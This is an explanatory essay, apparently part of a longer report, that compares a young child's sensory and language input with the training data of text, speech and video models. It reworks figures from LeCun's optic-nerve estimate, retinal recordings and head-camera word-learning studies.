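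Byte premiums help build child-sized corpora in several languages. Bazin and colleagues describe BabyBabelLM, which covers more than 45 languages with 100 million, 10 million or 1 million words each, depending on how much data exists. The fourth BabyLM challenge uses its English, Dutch and Chinese parts for a multilingual track. Equal word counts don't guarantee equal content, because some languages express in one word what English expresses in several. Words are also hard to count in written Chinese, which has no spaces to show where they end. Matching the corpora by byte premium avoids counting words. A corpus of 100 million English words takes up 533 megabytes, and its Georgian counterpart would need about 2.3 gigabytes.

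### Speech as text and speech as sound

A child receives most language as sound, and a recording of speech is thousands of times larger than its transcript. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a 2019 finding by Christophe Coupé and colleagues that speech transmits about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. CD-quality audio records 44,100 measurements of the sound wave per second at 16 bits each, or 705,600 bits per second for a single channel. The table applies these rates to speech at 150 words a minute. At that pace, 100 million words take about 11,000 hours.

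| Form of the speech | Bits per second | One hour | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language content, by Coupé's estimate | 39 | 18 kilobytes | 0.2 gigabytes |
| Transcript as a text file | about 107 | 48 kilobytes | 0.53 gigabytes |
| Telephone audio | 4,750 to 23,850 | 2 to 11 megabytes | 24 to 119 gigabytes |
| CD-quality audio, one channel | 705,600 | 318 megabytes | 3,500 gigabytes |

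Coupé's 39 bits per second is higher than the entropy of the transcript, which would be about 13 bits per second at one bit per character. The main reason is that Coupé's group predicted each syllable only from the one before it, while the figure of one bit per character is based on predictions from much more of the preceding text. Still, the difference between the two estimates is small compared with the difference between either one and the bit rate of the audio.

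The recording contains information that the transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking, their mood and which words they stress, and a child can learn from all of it. But most of the recording's bits describe the exact shape of the sound wave. Xie and Alanwar note that speech remains intelligible at telephone rates, which are 1 to 3 percent of the CD rate.

Measuring the child's language as sound and the model's as text makes the gap between their training data look far too small. The child's 100 million words fill 3.5 terabytes as CD-quality audio, so a 60-terabyte text corpus appears only 17 times as large. When both are measured as text, the corpus is 112,500 times as large.

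### Other common mistakes

Writers often treat words and tokens as the same thing. In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) compare their models' BabyLM training corpus of 150 million tokens with the 350 million words that an average college-aged person has experienced. They conclude that the models received a little less than half as many tokens as the person. But their tokenizer has only 8,192 entries, and *Parameter Golf* gives 3.7 bytes per token for a vocabulary of that size. At that rate, 150 million tokens are about 100 million words, which is less than a third of the person's total.

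Another mistake is to count the bytes used to store each token's index number instead of the bytes in the text itself. In 2024, LeCun put a corpus of 10 trillion tokens at 20 terabytes, or two bytes per token. As English text, it would be about 40 terabytes. An error of this size would make little difference to a ratio of 100,000 to one, but LeCun was comparing text with what a child sees. In his 2026 version of that comparison, the two amounts are about equal, so doubling one is enough to change which is larger.

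Treating storage size as information, as LeCun's comparison also does, causes a larger error. It overstates a 60-terabyte corpus about eightfold when the child's data is measured as an information rate. But published rates for nerves and speech usually still include some predictable content, so reducing the corpus to 7.5 terabytes can overstate the child's share instead.

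## Counting hours, images and video tokens

Hours are the simplest unit for sight and sound because they don't depend on a file format or tokenizer. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, which is 4,000 hours a year. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rate to convert recordings into years of childhood. The 16,000-hour figure is also consistent with the sleep-based total of 20,600 waking hours by age five, since the fifth year adds about 4,600.

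### Hours of video and speech

V-JEPA 2, a video model that Meta released in 2025, trained on over a million hours of video, more than 60 times a four-year-old's waking life. It learned by predicting an abstract description of hidden parts of a clip instead of their exact pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) lists mostly general YouTube videos as sources, plus 134,000 hours of tutorials. Only 168 hours are first-person video, which shows the world from the perspective a child always has.

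Speech models have trained on far more. *ConvexLLM* (2026) reports that Kimi-Audio, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, trained on about 13 million hours of audio, and Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's transcription model, on 5 million. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) describes SpeechCrawl, a collection with 7 million hours of English conversation, and *MiMo-Audio* (2025) reports "hundreds of millions of hours".

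| Learner or collection | Hours | Multiple of the child's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year-old, awake | 16,000 | 1 |
| V-JEPA 2, video | over 1 million | over 60 |
| Whisper large-v3, audio | 5 million | about 310 |
| SpeechCrawl, speech | 7 million | about 440 |
| Kimi-Audio, audio | 13 million | about 810 |
| MiMo-Audio, audio | hundreds of millions | 12,500 or more |

The table understates the gap in speech, because nobody is talking for most of a child's waking hours. A child in the average Denver home hears about 19 million words by age four. At 150 words a minute, that is about 2,100 hours of speech, and SpeechCrawl has over 3,000 times as much.

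LeCun's result that a four-year-old has taken in as many bytes as the largest text models therefore doesn't extend to models that train on video and sound. Those models have taken in many more hours of data than the child has.

The length of a collection can differ from the amount a model actually saw. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, trained a small model of the V-JEPA type on BabyView, the head-camera collection, which then had about 868 hours. The model processed 2.66 million clips of roughly two seconds each, or about 1,500 hours, so it saw the average hour almost twice. A similar model for SAYCam, the older collection from three children, processed only about 260 hours from a collection of 472. (Even that length varies between papers: *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) gives 478 hours, and the figures for each child in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020)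 add up to 499.)

The same check lowers the figure for V-JEPA 2. Xu and Cai report that one public version processed 405.5 million samples. If each covered two seconds, the total would be 225,000 hours, but about a quarter of the samples were photographs, which leaves roughly 170,000 hours of video. This is far less than a million hours but still more than ten times the child's 16,000.

Published hours can also leave out the data used to train parts that a model reuses. ConvexLLM's developers used at most 271,000 hours of audio to adapt their model, but they built it on Whisper's encoder, the part that turns sound into numbers. OpenAI had already trained that encoder on 5 million hours.

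### Years of reading

Writers often convert a text corpus into the time a person would need to get through it. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) says that a human who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. Another figure in circulation is 400,000 years. People usually quote both without their assumptions, but the calculation needs only three inputs:

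years = words in the corpus / (words per minute × 60 × hours per day × 365)

A person reading nonstop at 240 words a minute would read 126 million words a year. In 92,000 years, they would read 11.6 trillion words, or about 15 trillion tokens, which is the size of Llama 3.1's corpus. At eight hours a day, they would read 42 million words a year, or about 17 trillion words (22 trillion tokens) in 400,000 years. If the 92,000-year and 400,000-year estimates used these assumptions, they differ by a factor of three because of the length of the reading day and by a further factor of about 1.5 because of the size of the corpus.

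The 92,000 years could also have come from a different calculation. A child in the average Denver home hears about 4.6 million words a year, or 430 billion words in 92,000 years. That is reasonably close to the size of GPT-3's older and much smaller corpus, whose 500 billion tokens are about 375 billion words. This may be the more likely origin, since the institute was writing about how children learn language. The two possible corpora give the same number of years even though they differ in size by a factor of 27.

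DeepSeek's 25 trillion words would take about 200,000 years to read around the clock and 590,000 years at eight hours a day. A child would need 5.3 million years to hear them at the Denver rate. A figure in years is useful only if it comes with the corpus size, the speed and the hours per day.

### How many images a child has seen

Human vision is continuous, so counting images requires a rule for dividing it up. The simplest rule is one image per second. Another counts fixations, the short pauses between eye movements, which happen about three times a second. A third uses 30 frames a second, a common rate for video cameras and the one used for two of the three SAYCam children.

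The table applies each rule to 57.6 million waking seconds. It compares the results with ImageNet, a standard set of 1.3 million labeled photographs, and with the 1.7 billion internet images used to train DINOv3, a recent vision model from Meta.

| Rule | Images by age four | Compared with ImageNet | Compared with DINOv3's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per second | 58 million | 44 times as many | 3% |
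| Three fixations per second | 173 million | 133 times as many | 10% |
| 30 frames per second | 1.7 billion | 1,300 times as many | about equal |

The child has seen far more images than ImageNet contains under any of these rules. Compared with DINOv3's training set, the child's count ranges from one-thirtieth as many images to the same number. The equal count is the least convincing of these results, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost the same picture, while developers choose photographs for a dataset partly for their variety.

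Differences in frame rate can make the longer of two video collections the smaller one when counted in images. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (Orhan, 2021) uses 23 million images, taken at five frames a second from 1,301 hours of video. *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023) uses about 18 million, taken at one frame a second from 4,971 hours. The second collection is almost four times as long but has fewer images.

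### A count based on eye fixations

People recognize objects well even in badly distorted pictures. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) asked whether this is simply because people have seen so many images. They tested 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and participants then pointed to one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". Some pictures were covered in black and white specks, and others were warped and blurred. The youngest children made more mistakes overall, but distortion reduced their accuracy by nearly the same proportion as it did for adults.

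Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images each age group had seen by multiplying waking seconds by fixations per second. When children of about five look at pictures, each fixation lasts 390 milliseconds, which is 2.56 fixations a second. In 99.4 million waking seconds, this gives 254 million fixations. Much of what a child looks at hardly changes from one fixation to the next, so the researchers also divided the total by 3, 24 and 60. Their four estimates for a five-year-old are 254 million, 85 million, 10.6 million and 4.2 million images.

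Two of these inputs need correcting before reuse. The researchers describe the lowest estimate as one new image every minute, but dividing the fixations by 60 gives a new image about every 23 seconds. One image a minute would total 1.7 million. Their estimate of waking time also works out at 14.7 hours a day, but even a five-year-old is awake for only about 13. Using the sleep-based estimate instead lowers the highest count from 254 million to about 195 million.

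These corrections lower the children's totals, which strengthens the main conclusion that children need fewer images than models do. ResNeXt was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs 90 times over, so it processed 115 million images. That total lies between the two highest estimates for a five-year-old, but ResNeXt was clearly worse at recognizing distorted pictures. SWAG, the model that came closest to 13- to 15-year-olds, had processed 7.2 billion images, while the adolescents had made at most 779 million fixations.

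One model, BiT-M, is an exception if repeats don't count. Its dataset has 14 million different images, about as many as a six- or seven-year-old has seen, counting one image every nine seconds. It handled distorted images about as well as a child of that age. But training went through the dataset 30 times, for a total of 420 million images.

### Teaching models words from a child's recordings

Several groups have tested how much a model can learn from a child's head-camera video. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* describes the best-known experiment, which Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues published in 2024. They used 61 hours of video recorded by one child, Sam, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. At 4,000 waking hours a year, this is about 1 percent of the time Sam was awake in that period.

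The model had one network for still frames and another for the transcribed speech that accompanied them. Training adjusted both so that a frame and the words spoken with it had similar internal representations. In one test, the model had to choose which of four frames showed a named object, such as a ball, and it was right about 62 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. It did well on "sand" and "car" but no better than chance on "hand" and "room". It also recognized many objects in photographs from outside the recordings. These tests covered only nouns for visible things, so they don't show that 61 hours are enough to learn a language.

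Vong and Lake repeated the work with all three SAYCam children in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), using automatic transcription to obtain about seven times as much data. The models again learned to match words with objects, though their accuracy varied between datasets. They also made many passes through the recordings during training, but *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that a model can learn such matches from a single pass in the original order.

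BabyView has since grown to 2,701 hours from 51 children. Frank and colleagues trained models on the 2,441 hours in English, 40 times as much video as in the 2024 experiment. Their best model scored 81.6 percent at picking a named object out of four photographs. But it used a vision encoder from DINOv3, so its training data also included 1.7 billion internet images. Models whose encoders had learned only from BabyView frames scored far lower. The 81.6 percent is therefore not evidence of what a model learns from 2,441 hours alone.

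The same experiment shows that hours of recording can differ greatly in their value for training. Frank and colleagues had another AI model rate whether each utterance referred to something visible in the frame. The model rated 10 percent of utterances as matches, and a check against human ratings suggested a true share of about 16 percent. Training on only the matching 10 percent raised the best score to 88.8 percent, while training on the rest reduced it sharply.

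*EgoBabyVLM* reached a similar conclusion by keeping the amount of data roughly constant and changing its source. The researchers trained two kinds of model and tested them on words and grammar, where random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Training data | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView, 863 hours | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Instructional videos, 1,111 hours | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with written captions | 66.5% | 61.9% |
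| The same photographs with all captions shuffled | 48.8% | 49.4% |

Shuffling the captions left the number of images and words unchanged but removed everything the models had learned about which words go with which images. An hour of BabyView is closer to the shuffled captions than to the correct ones, because people often talk about things the camera can't see. Children still learn from such hours. The researchers suggest that children use cues these models ignore, such as where a speaker is looking or pointing.

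Children's progress over time also looks different from the models'. By their first birthday, children have been awake for more hours than the models of Frank and colleagues trained on, yet they recognize few of the test words. After that, their knowledge grows much faster with more data than the models' scores do.

### How much child-like video a model would need

In two studies, Orhan asked how much video a model would need to recognize objects as well as a person. Matching a person meant including the correct ImageNet label among five guesses 90 percent of the time. Both studies used mostly first-person video from adults and children, along with feature films. The models trained first on this video without labels, then on a small number of labeled photographs.

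In the 2021 study, the full 1,301 hours brought the models to only about 43 percent. Orhan also trained them on smaller portions of the video, then fitted a line to the results to estimate how much video they would need to reach 90 percent. With 13 labeled photographs per category, the estimate was about 900,000 years for one training method and 1.4 billion years for the other. Roughly doubling the number of labeled photographs cut these estimates to 6,400 years and 2.3 million years. Because such a small change to the test reduced the estimates by a factor of 100 or more, they are a poor basis for claims about children.

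The 2023 study reached a very different answer by increasing model size and image resolution along with the hours. Orhan trained 78 models and fitted a formula to their scores. The formula predicted that a model about four times as large as the biggest one tested, with images of 952 by 952 pixels, would need only 20,000 hours to reach 93.6 percent. With fewer labeled photographs, the same model would reach 83.5 percent and miss the standard. The best model Orhan trained scored 71.4 and 59.8 percent in these two conditions, so the near-human result is a projection.

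Orhan's years also need converting, because each day counts as 24 hours of video. The paper reports the 20,000 hours as 2.3 years, but a child takes almost five years to be awake that long. For distorted pictures, the requirement calculated from the formula was 14.2 years, or about 124,000 hours. A person accumulates that many waking hours by about age 24.

Models can learn some visual skills from much less data. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a model on 868 hours of BabyView, less than three months of waking life. The model was given one complete frame and a tenth of another taken a fraction of a second later, and had to fill in the rest of the second frame, which required working out how things in the scene had moved. Without any labeled examples, it could then track motion, judge which of two points was farther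 away and separate objects from their background. It was competitive with several models trained on labeled data for these tasks, and it judged depth correctly more than 90 percent of the time. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

A few hundred hours of video seem enough to learn about motion and depth, but current methods learn very little about words from the same recordings. The training method matters too. When Aw and colleagues trained a V-JEPA 2 model on BabyView, it did much worse than their own model at predicting how objects move when a hand pushes or lifts them.

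### The child's view in video tokens

A multimodal model, which processes images or video as well as text, typically cuts each frame into square patches and turns each patch into a token. This lets researchers count what a child sees in the same unit as a text corpus. A frame of 256 by 256 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, becomes 256 tokens. At one frame a second, a four-year-old's waking life comes to about 15 billion tokens.

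If a child's waking time rises from 13 hours a day at age five to 16 at age 18, a whole childhood contains about 90,000 waking hours, or 83 billion tokens.

Models differ in how finely they divide video into tokens. In the V-JEPA models that Xu and Cai describe, each token covers a 16-by-16-pixel patch across two consecutive frames. A clip of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels becomes 1,568 tokens, or 784 a second if the clip lasts two seconds. The last two rows of the table combine the patch sizes of Aw's model and Orhan's projected model with a camera's full 30 frames a second, which neither used.

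| Frames and patches | Tokens per second | By age four | By age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-pixel frames, 16-pixel patches, 1 frame a second | 256 | 15 billion | 83 billion |
| V-JEPA, 8 frames a second | 784 | 45 billion | 250 billion |
| 256-pixel frames, 8-pixel patches, 30 frames a second | 30,720 | 1.8 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 952-pixel frames, 14-pixel patches, 30 frames a second | 138,720 | 8 trillion | 45 trillion |

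In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, but gives no derivation. The first two rows give totals in the same range for sight alone. A total of 83 billion tokens by age 18 is about 1/400 of DeepSeek's 33 trillion. Only the last row exceeds DeepSeek's total, and most of its tokens would describe details that had not changed since the previous frame.

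Some writers nevertheless hold that a child's sensory stream matches or exceeds the largest text corpora. One calculation behind this view uses bits instead of tokens. If the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, a 12-year-old who has been awake for 200 million seconds has received 2,400 trillion bits. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at an entropy of four bits each, contains 160 trillion bits, a fifteenth as many. But at 256 tokens a second, the same child has received only about 50 billion tokens, nearly 800 times fewer than the corpus contains.

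The two results differ because Patel's comparison treats a video token as equal to a text token, while the calculation in bits treats every bit from the eye as equal to a bit of text. At 12 million bits and 256 tokens a second, each video token stands for about 47,000 bits of what the eyes send, while a text token stands for four bits.

Neither assumption is safe. Tokens are a good measure of how much material a model has to process, but developers set the number of video tokens by choosing a resolution and frame rate. In V-JEPA, the color values behind one token take up 1,536 bytes before compression, compared with about four bytes for a text token. The 45 billion tokens in the table's second row therefore correspond to 69 trillion bytes of uncompressed video, more than half the size of DeepSeek's corpus stored as text. A count in bits avoids the developers' choices, but it includes a lot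 of visual detail that a child may never use.

When both sides of the comparison are video, the ratio is the same in hours as in tokens. At 784 tokens a second, a million hours of video come to 2.8 trillion tokens, 62 times the four-year-old's 45 billion. Comparing a child's sight with a text-only corpus leaves out the images and video that models such as Llama 4 Scout train on.

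## Calculating how many bytes reach a child's brain through the eyes

LeCun estimates how much visual data a child has received by multiplying the number of nerve fibers from the eyes to the brain, the bytes each fiber carries per second, and the seconds the child has been awake. He has presented two versions of this estimate. In the first, a four-year-old has received about 50 times as much data as a large language model, while in the second the two amounts are nearly equal.

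### The two versions

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a lecture at Harvard, assumed two million optic nerve fibers, 10 bytes per second for each fiber, and 16,000 waking hours by age four:

2,000,000 fibers × 10 bytes per second × 57,600,000 seconds = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

By this estimate, the child's brain receives 1,150 terabytes through the eyes. The language model's training data is 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. The child's total is 58 times as large, rounded to 50 in the original estimate, and it passes the model's after about 300 waking hours, which a newborn reaches in the first five weeks of life.

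By September 2025, LeCun had changed three of the inputs. In his slides for a talk at New York University (LeCun, 2025), each fiber carries about one byte per second instead of ten, and the model is trained on 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. He used the same figures at Brown University in April 2026, in slides titled *World Models* (LeCun, 2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Optic nerve fibers, both eyes | 2 million | 2 million |
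| Bytes per fiber per second | 10 | 1 |
| Waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Child's total | 1,150 terabytes | 115 terabytes |
| Tokens in the corpus | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Model's total | 20 terabytes | 90 terabytes |
| Child's lead | 58 times | 1.3 times |

The child's lead shrank by a factor of 45. The lower rate per fiber accounts for a factor of 10, the larger corpus for 3, and the larger number of bytes per token for 1.5. The newer slides still conclude that the child "has seen more data than an LLM", but that depends on how many bytes are counted per token. At four bytes, the average for English text, 30 trillion tokens come to 120 terabytes, and the model has seen slightly more data than the child.

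The 2026 slides also give the assumptions behind the estimate that a person would need 400,000 years to read such a corpus: 20 trillion words, 250 words a minute and nine hours a day. The 2025 slides give 450,000 years at 12 hours a day, but those inputs yield only about 300,000.

A social media post by LeCun, which Le (2025) reproduces in *Model Distillation*, contains an error in its calculation of the text data. It multiplies 10 trillion tokens by 0.75 words per token and then by two bytes per token, which mixes units, and arrives at 10 terabytes. The post's conclusion that the child has 50 times more data fits the 20 terabytes on the slides.

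### What LeCun concludes about text

LeCun concludes that text alone cannot produce human-level AI, but *AI for the Real World*, by Gamble, reports that LeCun believes in language models for coding and mathematics. He otherwise considers them essentially a dead end, according to Brown University (2026), and wants systems that learn from images, video, audio and scientific measurements.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun argues from the size of the child's lead in bytes that people receive far more information through their senses than through language, and that most human knowledge therefore comes from observing the world and interacting with it. Fridman objects that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text may contain much more information than a byte of vision. LeCun answers that the environment is far richer than anything language can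 express. He adds that people who build something or pick up an object rely on mental models that have little to do with words.

His answer is about what text leaves out, and its strength doesn't depend on the byte counts. His conclusion hasn't changed even though the child's lead has since fallen from 58 times to almost nothing, so the calculation seems to illustrate his view more than support it.

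The numbers do support the narrower claim that a child receives far more data through the eyes than through language. A child in the average Denver home hears about 19 million words by age four, or roughly 100 megabytes as text. At one byte per fiber per second, the eyes deliver more than a million times as much. This comparison doesn't show how much of the child's knowledge came from each source.

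In his post, LeCun's second point against text is that it is scarce. He wrote that 10 trillion tokens was nearly all the good text publicly available on the internet. DeepSeek has since trained a model on 33 trillion tokens, so either the supply was larger than he thought or developers have found other material to add.

### How Koch and colleagues measured what a retina sends

The main experimental evidence on the rate per fiber comes from guinea pigs. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded the signals of retinal ganglion cells while they projected films of natural scenes onto guinea-pig retinas. The films imitated four kinds of motion: sudden shifts of gaze, the flow of a scene past a moving animal, moving objects, and the small movements an eye makes while fixed on one spot. Each film lasted less than half a minute, and the researchers showed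 it 60 to 100 times.

They needed the repeats to separate signal from noise. A ganglion cell communicates through spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. The researchers divided time into slots of five milliseconds and noted whether the cell fired in each. The entropy of these patterns over a whole film measures how varied the cell's output is. Some of the variety is noise, because a cell responds a little differently each time it receives the same image. The differences between repeats at the same moment of the film measure this noise, so the researchers could subtract it:

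information rate = total entropy per second − noise entropy per second

The average rates ranged from 6 to 13 bits per second across the seven cell types they identified. The choice of film made little difference.

To get a figure for the whole nerve, Koch and colleagues estimated how many ganglion cells of each type a guinea-pig retina contains. About 6,000 of the 100,000 cells are the fastest type. Each sends 13 bits per second, so together they send 78,000. The researchers did the same for the other types they had studied. They assigned 9 bits per second to each of the remaining cells, about 30 percent of the total, because that was the average for 18 cells they had recorded but could not classify. The total came to 875,000 bits per second.

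A human eye has about ten times as many ganglion cells as a guinea pig's. If these cells carry as much information on average, a human optic nerve transmits 8.75 million bits per second, which people usually round to 10 million. This is 8.75 bits, or 1.1 bytes, per second for each fiber. LeCun's newer figure of one byte per fiber is close to this estimate, while his older figure was about nine times too high. He may have mistaken the rounded value of 10 bits for 10 bytes, but his slides don't give a source.

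At least one reader noticed the problem in 2024. In a forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, the reader checked LeCun's figures, found an estimate of 8.75 million bits per second per eye on a question-and-answer site, and suggested dividing the child's total by ten. That estimate is exactly ten times the guinea-pig result, so it probably comes from the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Some support does come from a 1980s table by the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann, cited by Xie and Alanwar, which also gives 10 million bits per second for vision.

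The human figure assumes that human cells transmit information at the average guinea-pig rate, which is one of two assumptions that could be wrong. The nerve would transmit 6 million bits per second if every human cell matched the slowest guinea-pig type, and 13 million if every cell matched the fastest.

The other assumption is that each cell sends separate information. Neighboring ganglion cells respond to overlapping patches of the scene, so adding up their rates counts some information more than once. Koch and colleagues say that they ignored these correlations and that a net figure would have to include them. The true rate is therefore probably lower than 8.75 million, but their data doesn't show by how much.

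### Capacity and measured rate

LeCun's older figure is close to the most that an optic nerve could transmit. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates this limit from the number of spikes. A neuron conveys about two bits per spike, and a very strong stimulus can drive ganglion cells to an average of 50 spikes per second. With a million fibers, this gives 100 million bits per second "or less". LeCun's ten bytes per second per fiber gives 80 million bits per second for each nerve, which is 80 percent of that limit.

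The figure of 80 million is a limit, which the eyes would sustain only if every fiber fired about 40 times a second for as long as the child was awake. The guinea-pig cells averaged only 3 to 8 spikes per second, depending on the type, while the films of natural scenes were running. Treating the limit as the actual rate is like assuming that a teletype sends 50 bits per second when its operator is typing English at 10.

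Faster firing also brings diminishing returns, because each spike becomes less surprising. Koch and colleagues calculate the most that a cell could convey at a given firing rate with this formula:

C = −[RΔt log₂(RΔt) + (1 − RΔt) log₂(1 − RΔt)] / Δt

R is the average number of spikes per second and Δt is the length of a time slot, 0.005 seconds, so RΔt is the probability of a spike in a slot. The part in brackets is Shannon's entropy formula for two outcomes, spike or no spike. Dividing by Δt converts bits per slot into bits per second.

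C is 28 bits per second for a cell that fires four times a second and 144 for one that fires 40 times. It peaks at 200 bits per second when the cell fires 100 times a second. Real cells achieve only about 30 percent of C, mostly because of noise, so a cell conveys about 43 bits per second at 40 spikes per second and about 60 at 100. On these assumptions, a cell can't convey 80 bits per second. It could if strong stimulation made it much less noisy, or if it used timing differences shorter than five milliseconds.

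### Counting at the cones

The total also depends on where along the visual pathway the bits are counted. Light first reaches the photoreceptors, including the cones, which handle daylight and color vision. Zheng and Meister estimate that one human cone can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye's six million cones can therefore transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second in total, 185 times the rate for the optic nerve estimated by scaling up measurements.

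Over a four-year-old's waking life, the cones of both eyes would produce about 23,000 terabytes of data, 175 times the 132 terabytes that DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens take up as English text. Cells in the retina combine and compress the cones' signals before the optic nerve's million fibers carry the result out of the eye. Even with the nerve at its upper limit, the brain receives less than a tenth as much data as the cones produce.

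A comment on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety, shows how much this choice matters. The commenter multiplied a sensory rate of a billion bits per second by 400 million waking seconds, which a person reaches at about age 20, and got 400,000 trillion bits, or 50 petabytes. The commenter called this an upper bound and noted that sensory data is highly redundant. At the measured rate for two optic nerves, the total over the same 20 years is about 0.9 petabytes.

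### Two eyes looking at one scene

LeCun's count of two million fibers includes both eyes in full. The eyes are only a few centimeters apart and see mostly the same things, so their nerves carry much of the same information. The second eye adds the outer edge of the field of view on its side and small differences in perspective that help the brain judge distance.

The LessWrong post that drew this comment, published in 2026, allows for the overlap by multiplying one eye's data by 1.2 instead of 2. The author doesn't derive this factor. At the measured rate, it lowers a four-year-old's total from 126 terabytes, which is close to the size of DeepSeek's corpus, to 76, which is clearly smaller.

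Correcting only for the overlap between eyes is also inconsistent. The total for each eye still includes the overlap between neighboring cells, because Koch and colleagues treated every cell as independent. An estimate of the traffic in the optic nerves should multiply the total for one eye by 2. Estimating the amount of distinct content would require removing both kinds of overlap, and nobody in this debate has done that calculation.

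Given these uncertainties, a reasonable range for a four-year-old is about 50 to 190 terabytes. The low figure comes from 6 bits per second per fiber and a factor of 1.2 for two eyes, and the high figure from 13 bits per second per fiber with both eyes counted in full. DeepSeek's 132 terabytes fall inside this range, so these measurements don't show whether the child or the model received more data.

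### What the other senses add

The calculation covers only sight. In the podcast interview, LeCun suggested that touch has a similar bandwidth and hearing a little less, which would at least double the child's total. The estimates that Xie and Alanwar collected are much lower. Zimmermann's table lists touch at a million bits per second, hearing and smell at 100,000 each, and taste at 1,000. Together these senses would add about 12 percent to his figure for vision. An estimate from the 1950s put hearing at 8,000 bits per second.

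The figure for touch is the weakest of these. Researchers have since measured single nerve fibers from the skin, but Xie and Alanwar found no modern estimate for the sense as a whole. The LessWrong post includes a guess that all the other senses together might double the visual total. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, recalled in a comment on the post that vision makes up more than 99 percent of sensory data, but said he hadn't checked. All these estimates except LeCun's change the total by no more than a factor of two, which is less than the uncertainty about sight alone.

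### The recalculation to age 12

The LessWrong post extends LeCun's comparison to a 12-year-old and corrects several of his inputs. It is the source of the earlier calculation, which multiplies 12 million bits a second by 200 million waking seconds to get 300 terabytes. The 12 million is 10 million for one eye, multiplied by 1.2 to account for the second eye.

For text, the post uses 40 trillion tokens, the size of the training corpus of Meta's Llama 4 Scout. It then compares the child with the model in four ways.

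| Rate for the eyes | Text corpus | Child's lead at age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 10 bytes per fiber | LeCun's 10 trillion tokens, 2 bytes each | 170 times |
| LeCun's 10 bytes per fiber | 40 trillion tokens, 2 bytes each | 43 times |
| Measured rate | 40 trillion tokens, 2 bytes each | 4 times |
| Measured rate | 40 trillion tokens, 4 bits of entropy each | 15 times |

The first two rows are based on fewer waking hours than the last two because they come from tripling LeCun's total for a four-year-old. If we used 200 million seconds for every row, the figures in the first two would be 200 times and 50 times.

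The third row uses two bytes per token, as LeCun's 2024 slides do. Stored as English text at four bytes per token, the corpus takes up 160 terabytes, which makes the child's visual data about twice as large as the corpus instead of about four times as large.

The fourth row replaces the stored text with its entropy but doesn't do the same for the child's 300 terabytes. Koch and colleagues subtracted noise, and the retina filters out some of what is predictable, but a lot of predictable information remains. When a child wakes up in the same bedroom every morning, the optic nerves transmit the room again each time. An experiment with films shorter than half a minute can't show how much of one day's visual experience a child could have predicted from the day before.

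The author acknowledges that the estimate leaves out redundancy over longer periods, so 15 times is an upper limit and the real ratio could be far below it. If the visual data shrank by the same factor of eight as the text, it would again be about twice the size of the text. If it shrank more than 15-fold, the text would be larger. LeCun grants in his post that video is more redundant than text, although he considers this an advantage for learning.

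The choice of age also affects the result. At the post's rate for the eyes, a four-year-old has received 86 terabytes, about half of the corpus as stored text. The child's total keeps growing after the model's training ends, so any such comparison favors the child if the child is old enough. Giving the age at which the child's total passes the model's avoids choosing an age for the comparison. At the measured rate for both nerves, a child passes DeepSeek's 132 terabytes shortly after turning four. This happens at about six and a half years with the 1.2 factor for overlap, and at about six months with LeCun's older rate of 10 bytes per fiber.

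### How each assumption changes the verdict

The first row of the table assumes a four-year-old with two optic nerves at 8.75 bits per fiber, and DeepSeek's corpus stored as English text. Each later row changes only one assumption from the first.

| Assumption | Child (terabytes) | Model (terabytes) | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 126 | 132 | About equal |
| Nerves at their upper limit | 1,440 | 132 | Child, 11 times |
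| Count at the cones | 23,000 | 132 | Child, 175 times |
| Second eye adds only 20 percent | 76 | 132 | Model, 1.7 times |
| Child aged 12 | 438 | 132 | Child, 3.3 times |
| Tokens at 2 bytes each | 126 | 66 | Child, 1.9 times |
| Text at its entropy, vision unchanged | 126 | 16.5 | Child, 7.6 times |
| Model also trained on a million hours of video | 126 | 2,380 | Model, 19 times |

Most of the child's large leads come from measuring the child's and the model's data differently. The nerve's upper limit compares what the optic nerve could carry with the text the model actually received. Counting at the cones includes data that never leaves the eye, and the entropy row compresses the text but not the visual data. The child's lead at age 12 comes instead from eight more years of visual input.

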